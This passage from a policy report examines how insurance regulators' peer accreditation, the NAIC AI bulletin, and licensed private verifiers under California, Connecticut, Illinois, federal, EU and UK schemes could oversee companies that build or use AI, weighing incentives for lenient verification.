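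Unlike AI developers, many deployers, such as hospitals, already face inspections and penalties backed by public authority, but accreditors and CMS have so far applied little of this power to AI. For deployers, the nuclear example is mainly an argument for using existing regulators, because a new association of hospitals would have little reason to punish its members. Small software companies and ordinary businesses that use AI lack the nuclear industry's shared exposure to one another's failures, and most have no accreditor.

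Hospitals that use the same software are an exception. A bad update could affect all of them in the same week, so each has a reason to care what the others find. They could pool their error reports and copy INPO's peer visits by letting a nurse or data analyst from one hospital watch how staff at another use the software. This would take a few days of each hospital's staff time a year. A hospital that ignored the visitors' findings would face no consequence unless its accreditor or CMS could also see them.

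## State insurance departments and the insurance commissioners' AI bulletin

State insurance departments have a stronger reason than most hospitals to check one another's work. An insurer based in one state may sell policies in forty, and if its home regulator misses signs that it is running out of money, customers in the other states may go unpaid. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private association of the states' chief insurance regulators, has accredited its members' departments since 1990, and every state is now accredited. In 2023 the NAIC also issued a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, but states are not required to adopt it, and about half have not.

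### How regulators accredit one another

The program began after several large insurers failed in the mid-to-late 1980s. A congressional inquiry into the failures opened in May 1988, and the NAIC began discussing standards that September, according to NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026). The NAIC adopted the standards in June 1989 and a formal certification program a year later. An NAIC briefing calls accreditation "a key defense against federal intrusion". The commissioners were therefore in a similar position to the nuclear utilities, which policed one another partly because a federal agency might otherwise do it.

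For ordinary life and property insurers, a state has to meet 22 legal standards. Many require the state to have a particular model law drafted by the NAIC or something "substantially similar". One requires insurers to hold capital in proportion to their risks, and another requires a yearly audit by independent accountants. Other standards cover the department itself, such as whether it has enough qualified examiners and acts on what they find.

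A full review takes place every five years, with a shorter one in each year between. The department first fills in a self-evaluation, and NAIC lawyers check the state's laws. A team of about three to eight people then spends three to five days on site, reading the files on selected insurers and interviewing staff. The NAIC, not the department, pays the reviewers, though the department may object to particular reviewers. A committee of regulators decides in a closed session and can put a state on probation or suspend or revoke its accreditation.

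A state loses no federal money when it loses accreditation, and the effects fall first on its insurers. Each state requires periodic examinations of the insurers it licenses, but it may accept a report from another state's department if that department was accredited at the time. An insurer licensed in 30 other states normally faces one examination, but it could face many more if its home department lost accreditation. Its managers would then have a good reason to ask the legislature to pass whatever law was missing. This pressure doesn't always work quickly. Insurance Journal's *New York Earns Accreditation by Insurance Commissioners’ Group* (2009) reports that the NAIC accredited New York's department in September 2009, 19 years after the program began.

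Early evidence on whether accreditation improved regulation was discouraging. GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (1992) found that more states had adopted the NAIC's standards, but GAO was not convinced that accredited departments could regulate insurers effectively. Most of the standards were general, review teams interpreted them loosely, and the program paid too little attention to how departments used their powers. Hospital accreditation shows the same gap between compliance and results. GAO's criticism is 34 years old, however, and the standards now cover how promptly departments act on bad findings as well as what their laws say.

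### What the AI bulletin asks of insurers

Most large insurers use AI or are considering it. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) summarizes NAIC surveys in which 88% of car insurers, 84% of health insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. The car insurance figure is from 2021 and is probably higher today. Insurers commonly use AI to set prices, decide whom to insure, handle claims and look for fraud.

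The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted its AI bulletin on December 4, 2023. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written program for its AI systems that covers every stage of its business, from designing a policy to paying claims. The program should include risk controls and internal audits, and senior managers should run it and answer to the board. The program is meant to prevent an "adverse consumer outcome", meaning a decision that harms a customer and breaks insurance rules. The insurer should also tell customers when it uses AI.

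Suppose a home insurer buys software that estimates roof damage from photographs. In its written program, the insurer would state who approved the software, how it checks the estimates, and what happens when a customer disputes one. The insurer should also keep records on the vendor's model and data because an examiner may ask for them, but those records can be difficult to get. About 16% of home insurers and 12% of health insurers told the NAIC that they used outside data or models under contracts that limited what regulators could see.

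The bulletin sets no minimum accuracy and no schedule for testing. Cole and colleagues propose adding recommended testing intervals, baseline tests for fairness, accuracy and drift, and a yearly form on which each insurer would report where it uses AI. The form is probably the more useful idea, because regulators could use it to decide which insurers to examine first. In 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign of significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin.

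### Whether accreditation requires the bulletin

NAIC accreditation doesn't require states to adopt the AI bulletin. None of the 22 legal standards mentions AI, and all 50 states are accredited, although only 24 have adopted the bulletin. In December 2025 the NAIC's committee renewed the accreditation of Idaho, Kentucky, Oklahoma and Vermont, according to Captive International's *Idaho, Kentucky, Oklahoma, Vermont renew NAIC accreditation* (2025). Idaho was the only one of the four that had not adopted the bulletin.

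The NAIC could turn AI rules into an accreditation standard, but its procedure is slow. Anyone proposing a new standard must explain how it relates directly to solvency, meaning an insurer's ability to pay its claims. The proposal then goes through public comment, a year's trial exposure and votes that need a 60% majority. If the NAIC had a model AI law ready and proposed it as a standard in spring 2027, states would normally have until January 2032 to comply. The accreditation committee can start a faster process with a three-fourths vote.

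The solvency test would also exclude much of what worries people about insurers' AI. A pricing model that badly underestimates flood damage could bankrupt an insurer, so a rule on testing it would qualify. A claims model that wrongly underpays Black homeowners might make the insurer more profitable, so a rule against it would be hard to justify as a solvency measure. The legal standards leave out most regulation of health maintenance organizations, though many of these organizations will be subject to AI standards through the NCQA accreditation described earlier.

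The NAIC could act more quickly and less visibly through its handbooks. Accreditation expects departments to examine insurers broadly as the handbooks describe, and changes to them don't require a four-year wait. If the NAIC added questions about AI to its handbook for financial examiners, accreditation reviewers could soon ask whether departments were using them. Departments may vary their methods, so this would be closer to encouragement than a requirement.

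### A required text and an optional one

The accreditation standard on corporate governance is a fair comparison for the AI bulletin because both concern how an insurer manages itself. The standard requires states to make insurers file a confidential annual account of their governance. The table compares the two, using the adoption list in NAIC (2026), which runs to May 1, 2026.

| | Governance disclosure | AI bulletin |
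|---|---|---|
| Needed for accreditation | Yes | No |
| What a state must do | Pass a statute or regulation | Commissioner issues a bulletin |
| Reach | All 53 accredited jurisdictions, if reviewers applied the standard | 24 states and Washington, D.C. |
| Match with the NAIC's text | "Substantially similar" | Little or no change |
| Pace | At least four years' notice for a new legal standard today | 24 adoptions in under 16 months, then one in the next 13 |

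The 53 jurisdictions are the states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. The NAIC's account of the program does not date each state's governance rule, so the comparison is better supported on reach than on speed.

Thirteen jurisdictions adopted the bulletin in the first half of 2024, eight in the second half and three in early 2025. Since then only Hawaii has joined. Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) found that states made few material changes to the text, so the states that adopted it are at least as uniform as accreditation would have made them. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance, some of it stricter. New York tells insurers not to use AI or outside consumer data in underwriting or pricing unless they can establish that neither is based on a protected characteristic such as race. The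 other 22 states have neither adopted the bulletin nor issued their own rules or guidance.

Accreditation probably explains much of this difference in reach. A bulletin needs only the commissioner's signature, while a required law usually has to pass a legislature, so without accreditation one would expect the bulletin to have spread further. GAO's 1992 finding that the accreditation program encouraged adoption also supports this explanation.

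But other factors could explain some of the gap. The bulletin is only three years old. The NAIC also asks how many jurisdictions have already adopted a model before making it a standard, which favors models that were already popular. AI is more divisive than solvency, and the commissioners were still arguing over the word "bias" days before they adopted the bulletin, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. Some commissioners may see no need for the bulletin because it interprets laws they already enforce.

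The number of states that have adopted the bulletin may also understate its influence. An insurer that operates nationwide will probably write one AI program for the whole company, so customers in states that have not adopted the bulletin may benefit from it.

### The position at the end of 2026

Regulators are building a way to check what insurers wrote. In March 2026, twelve states began piloting the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions for insurers, and planned to continue through September. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) says they used it in market conduct examinations (of how insurers treat customers), financial examinations and general inquiries. The pilot states include Florida and Louisiana, which have not adopted the bulletin, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026), so insurers may face questions about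 their AI even in states without the bulletin.

The revised supplement has four parts. An insurer first lists its models, separating those that directly affect customers from those that could materially affect its finances. It then describes its AI program, the details of particular models, including their risks and limitations, and the data they use. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* adds questions on explaining a model's results and overseeing outside vendors. One weakness is that the regulator may let the insurer choose how important a model must be before it has to be reported. The insurer has to disclose this threshold, but an examiner would need to notice if it was too high.

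These questions should reveal more than a written policy does. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice, according to minutes in NAIC (2026). Imsirovic suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged the AI's result or stopped the process, which would be a good test of whether oversight is more than a formality. Companies most consistently tell Imsirovic that a human is in the loop, mostly in conversation and with little documentation.

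Insurers' trade groups heavily criticized the project before it began, Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. States don't have to use the supplement. The NAIC planned to consider a final version at its mid-November meeting in Dallas, but it does not appear to have announced the outcome by early December.

The NAIC still has no model law on AI. *NAIC summer 2026* (Ross, 2026) reports that Michael Conway, Colorado's commissioner, wants one and warned that otherwise "somebody else will fill that void". When Colorado gave its attorney general broad authority over AI this year, the legislature left insurers out because the commissioner already regulated their AI. Other regulators think a model law is premature. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents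 consumers at the NAIC, replied that regulators could say that indefinitely because AI keeps changing.

Meanwhile, states are writing their own rules. Connecticut, which adopted the bulletin in 2024, has proposed requirements that go well beyond it. Insurers would have to test AI used in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis and have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). If other states follow with different versions, insurers will face the patchwork of rules that model laws are supposed to prevent.

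The federal government may try to limit these state efforts. An executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considers onerous, and it made no exception for insurance. The NAIC expressed "deep concern". In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI (Rozen and Shepardson (2026), in *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). Insurers mostly use AI rather than develop it, so the ban might leave much of the bulletin unaffected.

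State insurance regulators also have an unusual legal defense against federal preemption. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law doesn't override state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance. The National Council of Insurance Legislators' *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026) relies on that Act. Congress could still override the states by naming insurance in a new law.

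### Whether a private association should steer legislatures

Using accreditation to spread AI rules would raise an objection about democracy, because the NAIC is private and voters don't elect its committees. If it makes a model law a condition of accreditation, legislators can debate the law but can't change it much without exposing their state's insurers to extra examinations. Some standards also adopt NAIC manuals along with later revisions, so the requirements can change without a legislative vote. The legislators' council has drafted its own AI model law, which suggests legislators don't see the subject as the commissioners' alone.

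The NAIC can fairly reply that its members are public officials who answer to their own states. It notifies legislators' and governors' groups before changing the legal standards and gives states years to respond. A legislature may also refuse to adopt a change, since the NAIC can't enact laws. If states regulated insurers' finances too differently, Congress might take over, leaving state legislators with less say than they have now.

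This reply is persuasive for solvency, where one state's weak law can hurt customers in others and few people dispute the goal. It is less persuasive for AI. Whether an insurer may use a model that charges one racial group more on average is a political question, and legislatures should settle it openly. Accreditation could still do something useful and less contentious by requiring every department to have the legal power and trained staff to examine insurers' models. Each state could then choose its own fairness rules, and its examiners would be able to tell whether insurers were following them.

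## Proposals for licensed private verifiers of AI

Most AI companies have no accreditor, but a government could create a market of licensed private inspectors for them. California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 that begin to do this, and a draft federal bill would go further. Under the original proposal, the government would judge inspectors by results, such as how often the companies they oversee cause harm. California's law keeps the private inspectors but does not include judging them by results.

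### How a regulatory market works

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call the idea a regulatory market. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and again in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what result it wants and lets private firms work out how to achieve it. For the sepsis software, the market might work like this:

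1. The government sets an outcome, for example that sepsis software must catch at least 75% of cases in the hospitals that use it.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for a license and show that their approach achieves the outcome. One might test every update on old patient records, while another monitors the alarms in use.
3. Every company that sells such software has to hire a licensed regulator and follow its requirements.
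4. The regulators compete for the companies' business, but only on things like price and convenience, because each must achieve the required outcome to keep its license.
5. The government checks the results and can put conditions on a license, suspend it or revoke it.

Suppose two licensed private regulators each oversee ten AI vendors, and the government reviews 100 sepsis cases per vendor. Each regulator's vendors may miss at most 250 of their 1,000 cases. The first regulator's vendors miss 200 and the second's miss 350, a gap too large to be due to chance, so the government suspends the second regulator's license and its ten clients must find another regulator. The risk of losing every client gives a regulator a strong reason not to go easy on any one of them. Medicare oversees hospital accreditors in a similar way, but CMS does not judge them by patient outcomes at their hospitals.

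Judging private regulators by outcomes works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a regulator oversees ten AI developers so carelessly that each has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. There is still about a 60% chance that no catastrophe happens in the first five years, which would leave the regulator with a perfect record. Regulatory markets therefore suit harms that happen often enough to count, such as missed sepsis cases or wrongly refused insurance claims. Much of the recent legislation concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. For those risks, a government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead.

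*Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, warns against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe companies. Companies would learn which regulators check carefully and behave well under them, so those regulators would catch nobody, earn nothing and stop checking. The paper recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward from those that miss unsafe conduct they should have caught. A government could do this only if it had its own way of finding what they missed, such as the repeat visits in the Gujarat experiment on factory audits.

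### How California's SB 813 changed

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. Its sponsor is Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. It may also have a stake in the outcome. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), says Fathom expected only a handful of organizations to qualify as verifiers and counted itself among them.

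The first version would have rewarded certification by a verifier with a complete defense for anyone sued over an injury or property damage that the certified AI product caused, unless they had acted intentionally. The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

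McNerney agreed to replace this defense with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which contrary evidence could overcome, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By July 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It now proposed a seven-member commission to write safety standards, which the California Chamber of Commerce criticized, arguing that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 doesn't include the commission, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

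| Version | Who approves verifiers | What verifiers check | Benefit in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Whether developers take heightened care and follow best practices | Complete defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Particular models and applications | Presumption that the developer took due care |
| July 2026, with committee amendments | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Whether a system greatly exceeds the legal minimum | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
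| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The risks of a system, using methods the verifier proposes | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The final benefit is probably close to nothing. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts can already consider whether a defendant followed good safety standards. Under the law, nobody has to hire a verifier to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state. The state Senate approved the final text 37 to 0, which is less surprising given how little it requires of AI companies.

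### What California's law does about lenient verifiers

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, and it must consider grounds including conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

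This list of grounds for revocation omits harm caused by a product the verifier approved, which the 2025 version included. Verifiers must report to the state every year, but only on their methods, governance, funding and any changes to their application. They don't have to report how many companies failed their checks, or what happened to the customers of those that passed. The state could therefore catch a verifier that lied or kept bad records, but it would struggle to catch one whose checks were too lenient. The agency could fix some of this when it writes the procedures, because the list is not exclusive.

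A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rule prevents the most direct way of buying a favorable result, but companies in California can still choose a different verifier next time, as the plants in Gujarat could.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more broadly. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that from January 1, 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without joining a state registry, where the public can report misconduct. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the final summary doesn't mention this waiting period. Without one, an auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to understate its failings.

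### Connecticut, Virginia, Illinois and Congress

Connecticut's AI law, enacted on May 27, 2026 (Hunton (2026)), creates a pilot program that comes closer to a real regulatory market. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 5* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five verifiers from July 2027, and the pilot will end in June 2030. Each applicant must name the risks it will check for, define an acceptable level of each, and propose measurements and targets. The department's agreement with each verifier then sets the verifier's scope and minimum standards.

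Under the statute, each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, although Fathom describes the state as setting the safety goals. A verifier that wants business has a reason to propose a lenient definition. The department can reject it, but needs staff who can tell when a definition is too lenient.

Connecticut is better prepared than California to deal with a lenient verifier. It can revoke a verifier's approval if a material flaw in the verifier's methods leads a verified model to cause the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent. It can also revoke approval before any harm occurs if the verification process is ineffective or misleading.

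The legal benefit is narrow. A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for the specific risk that the verifier checked. The company can't use this evidence against the state, or if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. Courts might well have admitted such evidence anyway, so the rule may restrict companies as much as it helps them.

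The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 18 months after it begins. Verifiers will have to apply, win approval and find clients within that time, so the evaluation will probably show how many companies volunteered but provide little evidence of whether the pilot made anyone safer.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would originally have put IVOs into state law, but the version that passed only has a legislative commission evaluate the idea. Fathom (2026) reports votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the California Assembly committee that Ohio also has an IVO proposal.

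Illinois instead made audits compulsory. Its SB 315, which Steptoe (2026) lists as enacted by August, covers companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must hire an outside auditor every year, give it the materials it needs and publish a summary of the findings. State officials can see the full report. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for AI.

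The federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, combines the two approaches. Developers of similar size would have to retain a verifier licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office. The verifier would alert the US attorney general, and those of participating states, if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat (Fathom, *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). INPO had no such duty to warn the regulator about Peach Bottom. The draft would also restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July, some of the same lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that includes independent audits for the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

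### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has used licensed private assessors for decades to check products such as medical devices. A national authority approves each of these "notified bodies" and can suspend or withdraw its approval. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The AI Act extends this system to AI, but it requires outside assessment for fewer products than one might expect.

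The Act's requirements for high-risk AI cover two groups. The first is AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, where the AI counts as high-risk only if those laws require an outside assessment. The second is a list of sensitive uses. Under Article 43, the treatment of these uses depends on the type:

- Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need a notified body unless the provider fully follows recognized European standards, in which case it may assess itself.
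- Providers of AI for the other listed uses, including education, hiring, credit and some insurance, assess themselves.

The sepsis software would most likely need a notified body in Europe, because medical device law requires one for most software that informs treatment. The software that rejects 7,000 college applicants without anyone reading their applications would not need one. Its vendor would test the software, write the technical documentation and declare that it complies. This is close to an attestation, though the authorities can demand the documents and fine a company that breaks the rules.

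These requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In 2026, lawmakers agreed on amendments, first proposed by the European Commission in November 2025, that moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The EU needed this delay despite having several years, a large budget for standards and an existing network of assessors, so American states that hope to have working verifiers by 2028 are probably too optimistic.

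### Why Britain decided to wait

In its September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the British government decided that it was too early for UKAS, the national accreditation body, to accredit the firms that check AI, because accreditation needs settled standards to judge them against. It preferred to begin with the people who do the checking, through a voluntary code of ethics and a shared description of the skills they need. These could later support a scheme to certify or register these professionals. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new ways of testing AI.

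This order makes sense if the main problem is that nobody agrees on what a competent assessor does. But a voluntary code creates no demand for assessments. A British college that buys admissions software is still not required to have anyone check it.

### The case against licensed verifiers

Critics of the first California bill objected most to its legal protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis argued that a certified developer would have little reason to look for new risks, and that companies using the product would have a reason not to look, since only intentional harm could cost them anything. They would learn to avoid knowing. I find no good answer to this in the supporters' letters, which mostly argue that

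AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate, which is a reason to use private experts but not to shield their clients from lawsuits. Supporters answered the objection better by dropping that protection, as McNerney eventually did.

Giving it up, however, left voluntary verification with little to offer companies. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* says certification would serve as a "gold standard" seal, and customers may ask for one, as they do with ISO/IEC 42001. But careless companies are unlikely to volunteer, which is also a weakness of the Joint Commission's AI certification. Hadfield and Clark's original proposal avoided this problem by requiring companies to hire a private regulator.

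The federal draft would also shield the verifiers themselves from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Small nonprofits might refuse the work without some protection, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But a shield removes one of the few penalties for a lenient verifier, so it should at least exclude verifiers that ignored obvious warnings.

The second worry is that competition will lead verifiers to lower their standards to attract clients, which the Judiciary Committee's analysis called a "race to the bottom". Hadfield and Clark reply that a verifier can't compete on leniency if the government revokes the licenses of those that miss the required outcome. This works only if the government measures the outcome; otherwise, verifiers are in much the same position as the college accreditors.

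There are also too few people who can do the work. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent." Their members would have to pay for audits, but Fathom's estimate that there are only a handful of qualified verifiers supports their claim. Serious investigations can also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI processing, on credits that OpenAI paid for, to investigate a hack in which OpenAI had an obvious interest.

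A routine check of a sepsis alarm would cost far less. But a verifier that depends on a developer for computing power has a conflict of interest even if it takes no fee. Anthropic has proposed that government or a pooled fund pay for evaluators, which would resemble the central payment in Gujarat. Defenders of licensing argue that the profession will grow only if someone creates demand and sets entry requirements. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the California laws were a first step toward a system that requires more audits.

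The lack of settled tests may be the hardest problem. TechNet wanted California to rely on established bodies such as ISO, and warned that states would write conflicting definitions of good practice. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, replied that technical requirements written into law could be obsolete before they take effect, so independent experts should keep revising them. Letting each verifier invent its own tests is a good way to find useful ones, but it makes the verifiers' results impossible to compare. If one verifier reports that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 2% of its tests and another reports 6% for a different chatbot, the second verifier may have asked harder questions.

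Connecticut could check verifiers for leniency cheaply. The department could write 500 hidden questions, put them to every verified chatbot, and compare the results by verifier. A verifier whose approved products did much worse than the others' would have to explain why. The state would learn about leniency before anyone was hurt, and the verifiers could keep using their own methods.

### Which schemes reach the organizations that use AI

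Most of these schemes check whoever builds the AI.

| Scheme | Who must undergo a check | Whether it reaches deployers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Yes, if they volunteer |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Mainly through the models they use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models, above $500 million in revenue | No |
| Federal draft | Much the same group | No |
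| EU notified bodies | Providers of some high-risk systems | Only if they become providers, for example by substantially modifying a system |
| British roadmap | Nobody | Yes, if they buy an assessment |

The EU gives deployers their own duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee a high-risk system, but no notified body visits to check that they carry them out. Connecticut requires its verifiers to reassess a model after a material change in where or how companies use it, which helps if someone tells the verifier about the change.

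Checking developers means that one good test of a sepsis alarm can help every hospital that buys it, and a vendor can afford the test more easily than a 90-bed hospital can. But the test can't show how the alarm performs on a particular hospital's patients, or whether the night shift has muted it. The hospital's accreditor could check both, and could accept a licensed verifier's report on the alarm's local performance. One team of statisticians at a verifier could run the local test for 50 small hospitals, so the accreditor's surveyors could spend their time talking to nurses about how they use the alarm.
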